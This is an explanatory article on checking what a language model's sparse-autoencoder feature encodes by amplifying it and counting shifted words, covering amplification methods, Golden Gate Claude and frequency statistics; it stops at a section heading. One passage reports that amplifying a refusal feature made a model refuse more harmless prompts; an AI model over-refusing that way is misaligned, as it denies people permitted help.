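# Testing what a language model's internal feature encodes by amplifying it and counting the words that follow

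## What is an internal feature, and what does it mean to amplify one?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text so far. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this research studies *features*, which are directions in the activations that researchers treat as single units of meaning or function. A model may have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for mistakes in computer code, or for the task of translating.

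Researchers usually have a guess about what a feature means, which can be wrong. One common way to check is to amplify the feature, which means making it more active than it would otherwise be while the model writes, and see which words become more frequent. If amplifying a supposed translation feature produces more words like "english" and "chinese", that supports the guess. How strongly it does so depends partly on what the feature is and how the researchers amplified it.

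### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a matrix converts that vector into a score for each possible next token. The model uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

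Information in this process flows only forward, so the residual stream at each position can reflect only the text up to that position. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about a bar that closes at four and one about a bar made of metal. At the word "bar", the model cannot yet tell them apart because the words that distinguish them come later.

Two hypotheses connect these vectors to features. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model represents more concepts than the vectors have dimensions, by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Neither hypothesis is settled. Jørgensen and Hansen call the first "somewhat contested". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues built the best-known set of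 features on these ideas in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They were fairly persuaded that the theory is useful but conceded that it had not been tested much.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does pack many directions into one vector, somebody has to unpack them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. It has two halves. The encoder takes the residual-stream vector $x$ at one position and computes an activation for every feature, that is, a number for how strongly the feature is present there:

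$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, and $d_f$ is its *decoder direction*, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Training penalises the autoencoder both for the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and for having features active. The second penalty makes the sum sparse. The autoencoder learns its features without anyone specifying which concepts they should represent.

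A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the autoencoder has four features, and at some position $x = (3, 4, 2)$. Say the encoder computes raw scores of −1, −2, 1.9 and 5. ReLU zeroes the first two, so only the third and fourth features are active. If their decoder directions are $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the bias is zero, the reconstruction is

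$$1.9 \times (0, 0, 1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 1.9)$$

which misses the original by $(0, 0, 0.1)$. That remainder is the reconstruction error, and it matters again below.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three on the middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35% unaccounted for.

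Each feature has an encoder side and a decoder side, and researchers normally treat the decoder direction as the feature itself. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the encoder is a detector, and the weights of a good detector may reflect more than the signal it detects, whereas the decoder has to build the vector out of its parts. Researchers also use the decoder direction for steering, which means pushing the model's output one way or another.

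A candidate feature, meaning one that researchers have picked out for testing, is partly a product of the autoencoder that supplied it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. A single San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same data, a reproducibility problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses.

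### Where a feature's label comes from

An autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number. To find out what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active (its top-activating texts), and write a short description, called a label, of what they have in common. No one can do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a second language model reads the passages and writes the label.

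*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in September 2024, describes a variant that draws passages from the whole range of activation levels, not just the top. Goodfire found that the method struggled with many of the most influential features. These often fire on punctuation or special formatting tokens, and the labelling model tended to describe them as being about the punctuation and miss what mattered, which was the information about the surrounding text that Llama 3 stored there.

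The choice of text also affects which features show up. Templeton and colleagues drew their passages from public web and book-like corpora that contained none of the dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model, and they warned that features concerned with dialogue might not show up clearly. Some features rarely activate. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports that 15% of the features in one autoencoder, which had 131,000 features per layer, never activated in ten million tokens of text.

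Labelling a feature takes several guesses, even with good passages. One of the Claude features fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It might have been specific to Python, so Templeton and colleagues tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, and it fired there too. It might have been a feature for typing errors, but it did not fire on typos in English prose, and it did fire on division by zero, which isn't a typo. They settled on "code error", but pointed out that these tests showed only what the feature responds to. A feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model.

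A label is a hypothesis mainly because top-activating texts are evidence about what activates a feature, while most people who read "code error" will take it as a statement about what the feature does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, interpreted features both by what activates them and by what changes in the output when one intervenes on them. Among the features with a reliable interpretation of each kind, the two interpretations were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. In standard practice, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe it in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, researchers write the label from the top-activating texts and then validate it by steering with that one feature at a typical strength. The code-error feature passed this kind of check when Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on a program without bugs and the model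 wrote an error message for a fault that did not exist.

### Three ways to amplify

"Amplifying a feature" covers three different operations, and papers do not always make much of the difference.

The simplest is to *add* a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$$

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanies a recent set of autoencoders for the Qwen models, describes this as a common form of steering, with positive $\alpha$ amplifying the feature and negative $\alpha$ suppressing it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale the decoder direction to length one, then add it at every token position in the prompt and the reply. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds it only at the final position. The value of $\alpha$ means little by itself because residual streams differ so much in size. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's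 three models, the average length of the residual stream vector ranged from 35 to about 1,577.

A second way is to *multiply* the activation that the feature already has by some factor $k$. Since the feature is already contributing $z_f d_f$, this amounts to

$$x' = x + (k-1)\, z_f\, d_f$$

In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) amplified a feature with $k = 2$ by computing its current contribution and adding it once more. Their word comparison is a plain example of the check.

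The third way is to *clamp* the activation, fixing it at a chosen value $c$ whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues split the residual-stream vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, replaced the one activation inside the reconstruction, and put the error back unchanged. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

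Written this way, all three operations shift the residual stream along the same direction. They differ in how far they shift it and in whether that distance depends on how active the feature already was. The table gives the coefficient on $d_f$ after each operation for a feature that starts out inactive, moderately active or very active.

| Operation | Starts at 0 | Starts at 5 | Starts at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
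| Add 10 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Multiply by 2 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The zero in the middle row is the important entry because it shows that multiplying does nothing where the feature is inactive. Since the autoencoder is sparse, a given feature is inactive at most positions in most texts. Adding and clamping activate it everywhere, including in places where the model would never have used it. Multiplying therefore tests what happens when the model does more of something it is already doing, while adding or clamping tests what happens when the feature is active in unrelated text. A study that multiplies needs features that are already active on its prompts. Shi and colleagues ensured this by keeping only features that were active on a large share of sample inputs for the task, giving 80% as an example threshold.

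*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares clamping and multiplying a single feature linked to refusing harmful requests. Clamping the feature made the model safer but hurt its general performance. Multiplying it by 100 did not affect general performance but made the model refuse slightly more harmless prompts, presumably because some of them contained alarming words that had already weakly activated the feature.

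Clamping turns a feature down wherever its activation was already above the target, as the last column of the table shows. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* cites this as a reason to add instead. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried a version of clamping that raises the activation when it is below the target and otherwise leaves it alone, but this made no significant difference. In their tests, clamping scored 0.088 on average and adding scored 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 2. Those scores combine the presence of the concept with fluency and with following the user's instruction, so they measure useful control of a model more than whether a feature's label is correct. They also don't rule out clamping as a steering method, since Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features that they had matched to the tags users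 put on Stack Exchange posts and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark.

Researchers can also find a direction to amplify without an autoencoder. They take a set of texts that show a concept and a set that do not, average the model's vectors over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Wu and colleagues add the resulting *difference-in-means* vector to the residual stream just as they add a decoder direction, and it steered somewhat better than the autoencoder features did (0.239 on the same scale). *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares the two kinds of vector. Other work, including *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), combines the approaches by using contrasting datasets to select and weight autoencoder features. Researchers choose the concept, and therefore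 the label, before they compute a difference-in-means vector, but the vector still needs testing because the two sets of texts can also differ in unintended ways.

### The Golden Gate Bridge, 2024

The best-known early case of amplification dates from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts that most strongly activated one feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder, nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated on descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist sights.

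Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation in the training data. When asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it was an AI and had none. According to Anthropic's announcement, with the feature clamped the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and went on to describe the bridge as its body. Clamping a related feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

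Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, its answer was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When they asked for a love story, it generated one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and the first suggestion he recorded was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

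Templeton and colleagues stressed that they had written the label only from texts in which the feature was active, then intervened in contexts where it was inactive. Doubling the activation would have had no effect in those contexts, because it was zero. The label correctly predicted what the intervention would do there, which is better evidence than more texts of the original kind would be. But the evidence consisted of striking replies, and they had picked this feature and the few beside it because they were easy to interpret. Mentions of a famous bridge are also easy to spot. A single reply is unlikely to show as clearly that a feature supposedly standing for "summarising" does so, which is why counting words is useful.

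### The test in four steps

1. Choose a candidate feature and fix its label before looking at any amplified output. Shi and colleagues took, for each of three tasks (translation, summarisation and mathematics), the feature whose amplification most improved the model's performance on that task.

2. Have the model write with and without amplification on the same prompts, so that a difference in topic cannot pass for an effect of the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reused six prompts throughout their steering runs. Three invited reflection, such as a request for a question that fascinates the model, and three were practical, among them a recipe for tomato soup and the steps for changing a flat tyre.

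3. Compare how often each word occurs in the two sets of output. The change is the lexical shift.

4. Ask whether the words that rose fit the label. In Shi and colleagues' comparison the translation feature raised "english" and "chinese", the summarisation feature "summary" and "topic", and the mathematics feature "answer" and "final". They read this as support for the view that the features encode concepts relevant to the tasks. The first pair fits its label closely. "Answer" and "final" fit mathematics too, but they would fit a quiz show just as well.

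## Why does amplifying a feature change the words a model uses?

Amplifying a feature can change the output in three ways. The added vector can reach the model's final matrix and directly favour some tokens. It can also change what later layers compute by altering the residual stream. And once the model has written a favoured word, that word becomes part of its input and can influence the words that follow. A word count combines all three effects, so it can rise for a word that the feature's vector doesn't directly favour.

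### The direct route

The final matrix is the unembedding, and the scores it produces are logits. It holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$. Leaving out a normalisation step for the moment, a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with $h$, the residual stream after the last layer:

$$\ell_w = u_w \cdot h$$

Since layers only add to the stream, a vector $\alpha d_f$ that researchers add halfway through the model is still a term in the sum at the end. If the later layers add exactly what they would have added anyway, the new logit is

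$$\ell'_w = u_w \cdot (h + \alpha d_f) = \ell_w + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot d_f)$$

Each token's logit changes by the strength times the dot product of the feature's vector and the token's vector. With a strength of 6 and a dot product of 0.5, the logit rises by 3. The same formula applies to multiplying and clamping, where $\alpha$ is how far the operation moves the stream along $d_f$.

In the simplest case, the vector added to the model is a token's own unembedding vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that adding this vector at the last layer makes the token more likely, and that the tokens nearest to a steering vector often relate to the concept it represents. The labelling method VocabProj ranks the vocabulary by closeness to the feature's vector without generating any text, whereas TokenChange runs the amplified model and measures which tokens'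 probabilities change.

Real models normalise the stream just before the unembedding. A common version, RMSNorm, divides $h$ by $r = \lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in $h$. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which one can fold into $u_w$.) Amplification changes the length of the stream, so $r$ becomes $r'$, and the logit becomes

$$\ell'_w = \frac{r}{r'}\,\ell_w + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,(u_w \cdot d_f)$$

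The first term is the old logit, scaled down if the stream has grown. The second term is the earlier push, divided by the new scale. Suppose the added vector is as long as the stream and at right angles to it. The stream is then 1.41 times as long, and every old logit falls to 71% of its value. That narrows the gaps between the tokens' logits, which tends to make rare words more likely, whether or not they are related to the feature. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) splits the effect of a perturbation in the same way, into a direct term and a rescaling of everything else.

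Normalisation also means that the logits depend only on the stream's direction. If $d_f$ pointed exactly along $h$, adding it would lengthen the stream without changing any logit. *READ* (2026) studied a video model with this kind of normalisation and found that 32–44% of a readout direction lay along the stream and therefore had no effect.

Researchers often ignore this and treat the scale as fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, they compared the fixed-scale estimate of the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the true direct effect. The average error was 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model from which they had removed normalisation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023)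 reports that the estimated and true direct effects differed only in magnitude for the components it studied in GPT-2. Together, these results suggest that the dot product is a better guide to which tokens a feature favours than to how strongly it favours them.

### From logits to probabilities

A rise in a word's logit does not translate into a fixed rise in how often the word appears. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

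$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

If one word's logit rises by $b$ and the others don't change, its odds, $p_w/(1-p_w)$, increase by a factor of $e^b$, which is about 20 for $b = 3$. The resulting change in the word's probability depends on its initial probability.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.1% | 20% |
| Odds before | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Odds after | 0.020 | 5.02 |
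| Probability after | 2.0% | 83.4% |
| Ratio, after to before | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 1.9 points | 63.4 points |

Both words received the same push. The rare word changed nearly five times as much as the common word when measured by ratio, but the common word changed more than thirty times as much when measured by difference. A list of the most increased words can therefore look different depending on whether researchers sort by ratio or by difference. A word that starts at 20% can increase at most fivefold, however strongly the feature promotes it.

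The starting point also varies across positions in a text. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make models better at mathematics. In the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer aligned most closely with the token "To". They added this vector at every position, but the probability of "To" rose mainly at the first token of the reply, where "To" is a natural way to begin.

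### The indirect route

The formulas so far assume that the later layers carry on as if nothing had happened. They don't, because they read the changed stream too. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits in a form that makes room for this. In the notation used here, with $x$ for the stream at the layer where the vector goes in,

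$$\ell'_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(x + \alpha d_f + R(\alpha)\big)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers add after reading the changed stream. The direct route is the $\alpha d_f$ term, and the indirect route is the difference between $R(\alpha)$ and $R(0)$.

The effect through later layers could matter more for a feature that stood for "this text is in French". The right French word depends on the sentence, so no fixed vector can favour it everywhere. Later layers could combine the feature with the rest of the context and pick the word. The words that became more likely would then be French, though the dot products might not favour any of them in particular.

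Sinii and colleagues compared the two routes in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding a vector either after the last layer or one layer earlier. A vector added after the last layer has only the direct route. A vector added one layer earlier also passes through one block, made up of an attention step, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. When they made the earlier vector skip the whole block, its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention step, more than half of the benefit remained, so the MLP produced much of it. The earlier vector also favoured different words. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with line breaks and the marks that open a comment in Python code. Some of this difference may come from the vectors themselves, since Sinii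 and colleagues trained each one separately.

The layer at which a feature is amplified matters for a related reason. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* that a fixed vector worked well in early and middle layers but worse near the output. Letting its strength vary from token to token recovered much of the loss. One explanation they offer is that when a vector is added late, few layers remain to adapt it to the context. If so, amplifying a late feature will tend to promote the same tokens everywhere, while amplifying an earlier one leaves more room for words that its own vector does not promote.

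In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how quickly later layers turn a steering vector into something else. They added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtraction completely removes the direct route, so any remaining effect must come from what the layers in between did with the vector. Across two models and four word tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish, the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. The indirect route therefore seems to need the vector to stay in the stream across many layers, with no early point after which the model can continue the task without it.

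Shih and colleagues also kept a task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not switch with them, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. For that part, the vector promoted a particular word more than an idea. The vectors were averaged from examples of a task and added at one position, at strengths chosen because they worked, so autoencoder features may well behave differently.

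### The feedback route

Even without amplification, a word that has already appeared in a text tends to become more likely to appear again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating a single token in the context is enough to start this self-reinforcement. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is stronger for sentences that were more likely to begin with, which matters here because amplification raises the initial probability of some text. Self-reinforcement is marked when the model always picks the most likely token, and *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that random sampling weakens it.

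An invented example shows how a small push can grow. Suppose a word turns up once per 1,000 tokens on its own account, and each use leads on average to 0.4 further uses later in the text. Those uses lead to others in turn, so the total is

$$1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.7$$

Amplifying a feature that doubles the word's odds raises the spontaneous uses to 2. The follow-on uses also double, to 0.8 per use, because the amplification still acts at positions where an earlier use has already made the word likelier. The total is now $2/(1-0.8) = 10$. Doubling the word's chances at each position has multiplied its count by six, provided the text is long enough for the chain of follow-on uses to run its full length.

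A speech experiment shows the same kind of growth. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes inserting the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, then counting how often the model used it over the next 20 seconds. The more often the researchers inserted the word, the more often the model used it. In written text, Sinii and colleagues found that starting the reply of an unsteered Qwen2.5-Math-7B with "To" gave about three quarters of the accuracy gain from the last-layer vector. They measured accuracy, not vocabulary, but the opening word evidently changed much of what followed.

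The model also stores intermediate results from earlier positions and reads them back through attention, so an amplified feature could affect later words through this cache as well as through the words already written. *VERS* (2026) separates the two effects using 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that a model wrote while being steered at paragraph breaks. The researchers ran the same answers through the model with and without steering, keeping the text fixed to remove feedback from the words. Steering changed the probability of tokens directly after a steered break by a median factor of 793. It changed the probability of all other tokens, which it could reach only through the cache, very little.

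That result applies to steering at a few positions, but many tests amplify a feature at every token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that interventions repeated at every step can build up across layers and over time until the text gets worse. A word count from such a test may include both kinds of carry-over.

Feedback can also work against the amplified feature, when on-topic words already in the text help the model stay on topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while amplifying an unrelated autoencoder feature at every token. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, though the feature was still amplified. To see how much the text contributed, they took 447 such cases,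 had the model continue from different openings with the feature amplified, and scored each continuation for relevance to the question. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text.

Amplifying a feature could also increase the counts of words unrelated to it, because the model may correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues amplified a feature for body positions during a question about probability, the model wrote about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake. If the model did this often enough, "wait" and "mistake" would join the list of increased words.

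Feedback may also shape the style of ordinary AI writing. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared the output of 13 models with human text and found that the models used headers about 169 times as often, on average. He suggests that a header makes further structured text more likely, which keeps the model in that style. He also notes that people ask models for explanations far more often than explanations occur in training text, and his comparison does not show how much each cause contributes. Comparing amplified and ordinary output on the same prompts largely removes the effect of what people ask for.

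### Why more strength does not simply mean more of the same words

In the direct route, strength only multiplies the feature's push on each word. A stronger push doesn't always produce more of every word the feature favours, because the probabilities must add up to one, so one favoured word can gain probability at another's expense.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what follows. Let $M_w$ be the rate at which the logit of word $w$ rises with strength, and let $p_w(0)$ be the word's ordinary probability. Then

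$$p_w(\alpha) = \frac{p_w(0)\,e^{\alpha M_w}}{\sum_v p_v(0)\,e^{\alpha M_v}}$$

and the slope of this curve is

$$\frac{dp_w}{d\alpha} = p_w(\alpha)\,\big(M_w - \bar{M}(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A word gains as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself keeps rising, because probability keeps moving towards words with a high $M$. Sooner or later it overtakes nearly every word, and from then on that word declines. Only the words with the very highest $M$ rise throughout, and only those with the very lowest fall throughout.

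Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words. A vector for joy does not promote "table" ($M = 0$), promotes "happy" ($M = 1$) and promotes "ecstatic" more strongly ($M = 2$).

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 66.0% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
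| 8 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

As the vector's strength increases, "happy" rises, peaks and then falls below its starting level, even though the vector favours it at every strength. The total for the two joy words rises throughout.

The theory also predicts that words outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than words inside it. This prediction needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, that each context contains words from only one concept, and that a word's probability depends only on whether it shares the context's concept, being higher if it does. It also assumes that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly and has no normalisation or later layers, so the indirect route does not exist. Finally, it assumes that the steering vector is a difference in means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that the assumption about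 contexts is unrealistic, and they leave autoencoder features to future work.

The rise and fall depends less on these assumptions than the order of the peaks does. It follows from softmax whenever each logit changes linearly with strength, so it would also hold for an autoencoder's decoder direction, to the extent that the direct route dominates. The order of the peaks also requires $M$ to be positive for target words and zero or negative for all others, which isn't guaranteed for real features.

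A word that peaks earlier may also peak at a negative strength, in which case it declines as soon as amplification begins, as "table" does. But a neutral word can rise at first if the context is full of words that the vector pushes down, because the vector pushes the neutral word down less.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for this pattern in eleven real models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, lying and mathematics. As steering strength increased, most of the tokens they plotted rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. However, they had chosen the tokens that were most probable at a very high strength, which favours tokens that remain probable at that strength. When they steered early layers, the tokens were less often related to the concept, as one would expect if the layers between the steered layer and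 the output were altering the effect of steering.

### What a count at a single strength can miss

A count at one strength gives only one row of a table like the one above. At strength 2, "happy" is 6.6 times as frequent as usual. At strength 8 it is only a third as frequent, and researchers who looked only there would conclude that the vector suppresses it. A target word missing from the list of increased words may need a higher strength to rise, or it may have already risen and fallen at lower strengths. In the theory, the total for a whole set of target words is a safer measure because it keeps rising as strength increases, but it is useful only if the researchers chose the set beforehand.

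The strength at which a word is most likely also depends on the context. At a given strength, further amplification can make the word more likely after one prompt and less likely after another, and a count that pools the prompts averages over the two cases.

At low amplification strengths, real changes can be too small to see in word counts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a token's probability may change a good deal while the token remains too rare to appear in samples. If a word's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, the word becomes ten times as likely, but its expected number of uses in 10,000 tokens rises only from 0.1 to 1.

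Very high strengths cause a different problem. As $\alpha$ increases, $\alpha d_f$ grows without limit, but normalisation inside the later layers keeps $R(\alpha)$ bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in this limit the logits converge to the values the unembedding gives for the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. The most frequent words are then mostly those closest to the feature's own vector, which researchers could have listed without generating any text.

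## How is a shift in vocabulary measured?

Word counts vary even without amplification. A model that samples its replies at random may use "bridge" eleven times in one batch and sixteen times in the next. To measure a shift in vocabulary, researchers need to estimate how much more often a word occurs under amplification, and how large a change chance alone could have produced. Their choice of prompts, sampling settings and word-splitting rules affects both estimates.

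### Prompts and samples

Researchers need to use the same prompts with and without amplification because models reuse words from their prompts. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, had GPT-5 interpret a footnote from a 1975 sociology paper, with or without a short paragraph of examples in the prompt. One version of the paragraph mentioned that authors may "enroll rival audiences". Adding this version raised the share of interpretations containing a form of "enrol" by 18 percentage points. Simons calls this reuse "lexical echo". Matching the prompts removes ordinary echo from the comparison, but amplification could still make the model echo its prompt more. The mathematics prompts of Shi and colleagues ask for a "final answer", and "answer" and "final" were among the words that became more frequent when they amplified their mathematics feature.

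The choice of matched prompts also matters. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* describes measuring each feature on a mixture of texts that activate it most strongly, random texts, and texts that activate it barely or not at all. Researchers can use this kind of mixture to check whether a shift depends on the feature already being relevant.

Rare words hardly appear in a small sample, so the total amount of text determines which words researchers can study. For a given total, many short samples give more independent starts than a few long ones, and a model that gets stuck repeating itself fills less of the text. But short samples miss whatever the model would have written later, and they give extra weight to opening words such as the "To" that Sinii and colleagues found.

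Both conditions also need the same length limit. Dividing a word's count by the total number of words corrects for length, but the share of texts that contain the word still depends on length, because a longer text has more chances to include it. When Simons had GPT-5 work through intermediate steps first, the share of interpretations containing "reference" fell by 35.6 percentage points. The interpretations were also shorter, at 388 characters compared with 607, so length may explain part of that fall.

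The sampling temperature $T$ also changes the size of the shift. The model divides every logit by $T$ before it applies softmax, so adding $b$ to a word's logit multiplies the word's odds by $e^{b/T}$. With $b = 1$, the odds rise 2.7-fold at a temperature of 1 and 4.2-fold at 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt give essentially the same text and add no information.

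*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports steering tests on three prompts per feature, at a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" of 0.9. This top-p setting restricts the model to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A word outside that group cannot appear, so a slight amplification that brings it into the group can raise its count from zero to several. The same feature at the same strength can therefore produce different word lists under different sampling settings.

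### From text to words

Researchers first have to reassemble the model's tokens into words. Splitting at spaces and punctuation works for English, but it would treat a whole Chinese clause as one word because Chinese is written without spaces. This matters when researchers are testing a feature that may relate to translation.

Many researchers then reduce words to a stem or base form. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate and counted "baby" and "babies" together as "babi". Combining forms makes a shift easier to detect because each item has a larger count, but it can merge words that are barely related. Simons kept some full word forms where a stem would have been too broad, and noted that the search pattern for "author" also matched "authority".

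Another common step is to delete function words such as "the" and "of" using a stop list. Monroe and colleagues argue that function words often top lists of differences because they are frequent, so deleting them just moves the next most frequent words up. In the speeches on abortion, a stop list would have left "Senate" looking like a Democratic word and deleted "her", which almost certainly had political content there.

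A comparison of model-written text supports keeping function words in the count. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes one model advising another on its next action, and compares the advice that changed the second model's action with the advice that did not. "Without" and "however" were among the five words most distinctive of the advice that changed the action, and a long stop list would have deleted both.

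### Differences and ratios

Let $y_1$ be a word's count in the amplified text and $n_1$ the total number of words there, with $y_0$ and $n_0$ for the ordinary text. The two simplest measures are the difference in relative frequency and the frequency ratio:

$$\frac{y_1}{n_1} - \frac{y_0}{n_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{y_1/n_1}{y_0/n_0}$$

Both are easy to understand, but they give misleading rankings because chance affects common and rare words differently. The table shows how far apart two samples of 10,000 words would typically be if nothing had changed and every word were an independent draw.

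| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count in each sample | 500 | 2 |
| Typical chance difference | 31 uses | 2 uses |
| Typical chance ratio | 1.06 | 2.7 |

Sorting words by difference favors common words, because their counts vary the most by chance, while sorting by ratio favors rare words, because a few extra uses can double or triple a small count. Monroe and colleagues found both patterns in the abortion speeches. When they sorted by difference, "to" was the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican. When they sorted by ratio, "April" ranked as more Republican than forms of "baby", which seem more informative. A Republican's odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

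Another problem with ratios is that they are infinite for any word that never occurs in the ordinary text. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small number such as 0.5 to every count, but obscure words still rank highest. They can also require a minimum count, but then the words that only just meet it tend to rank highest. Monroe and colleagues cite a list in the book *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best signal educated parents. A name needed at least ten uses to qualify, and they suspect that most of the top names had barely more than ten.

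### Two statistics that allow for chance

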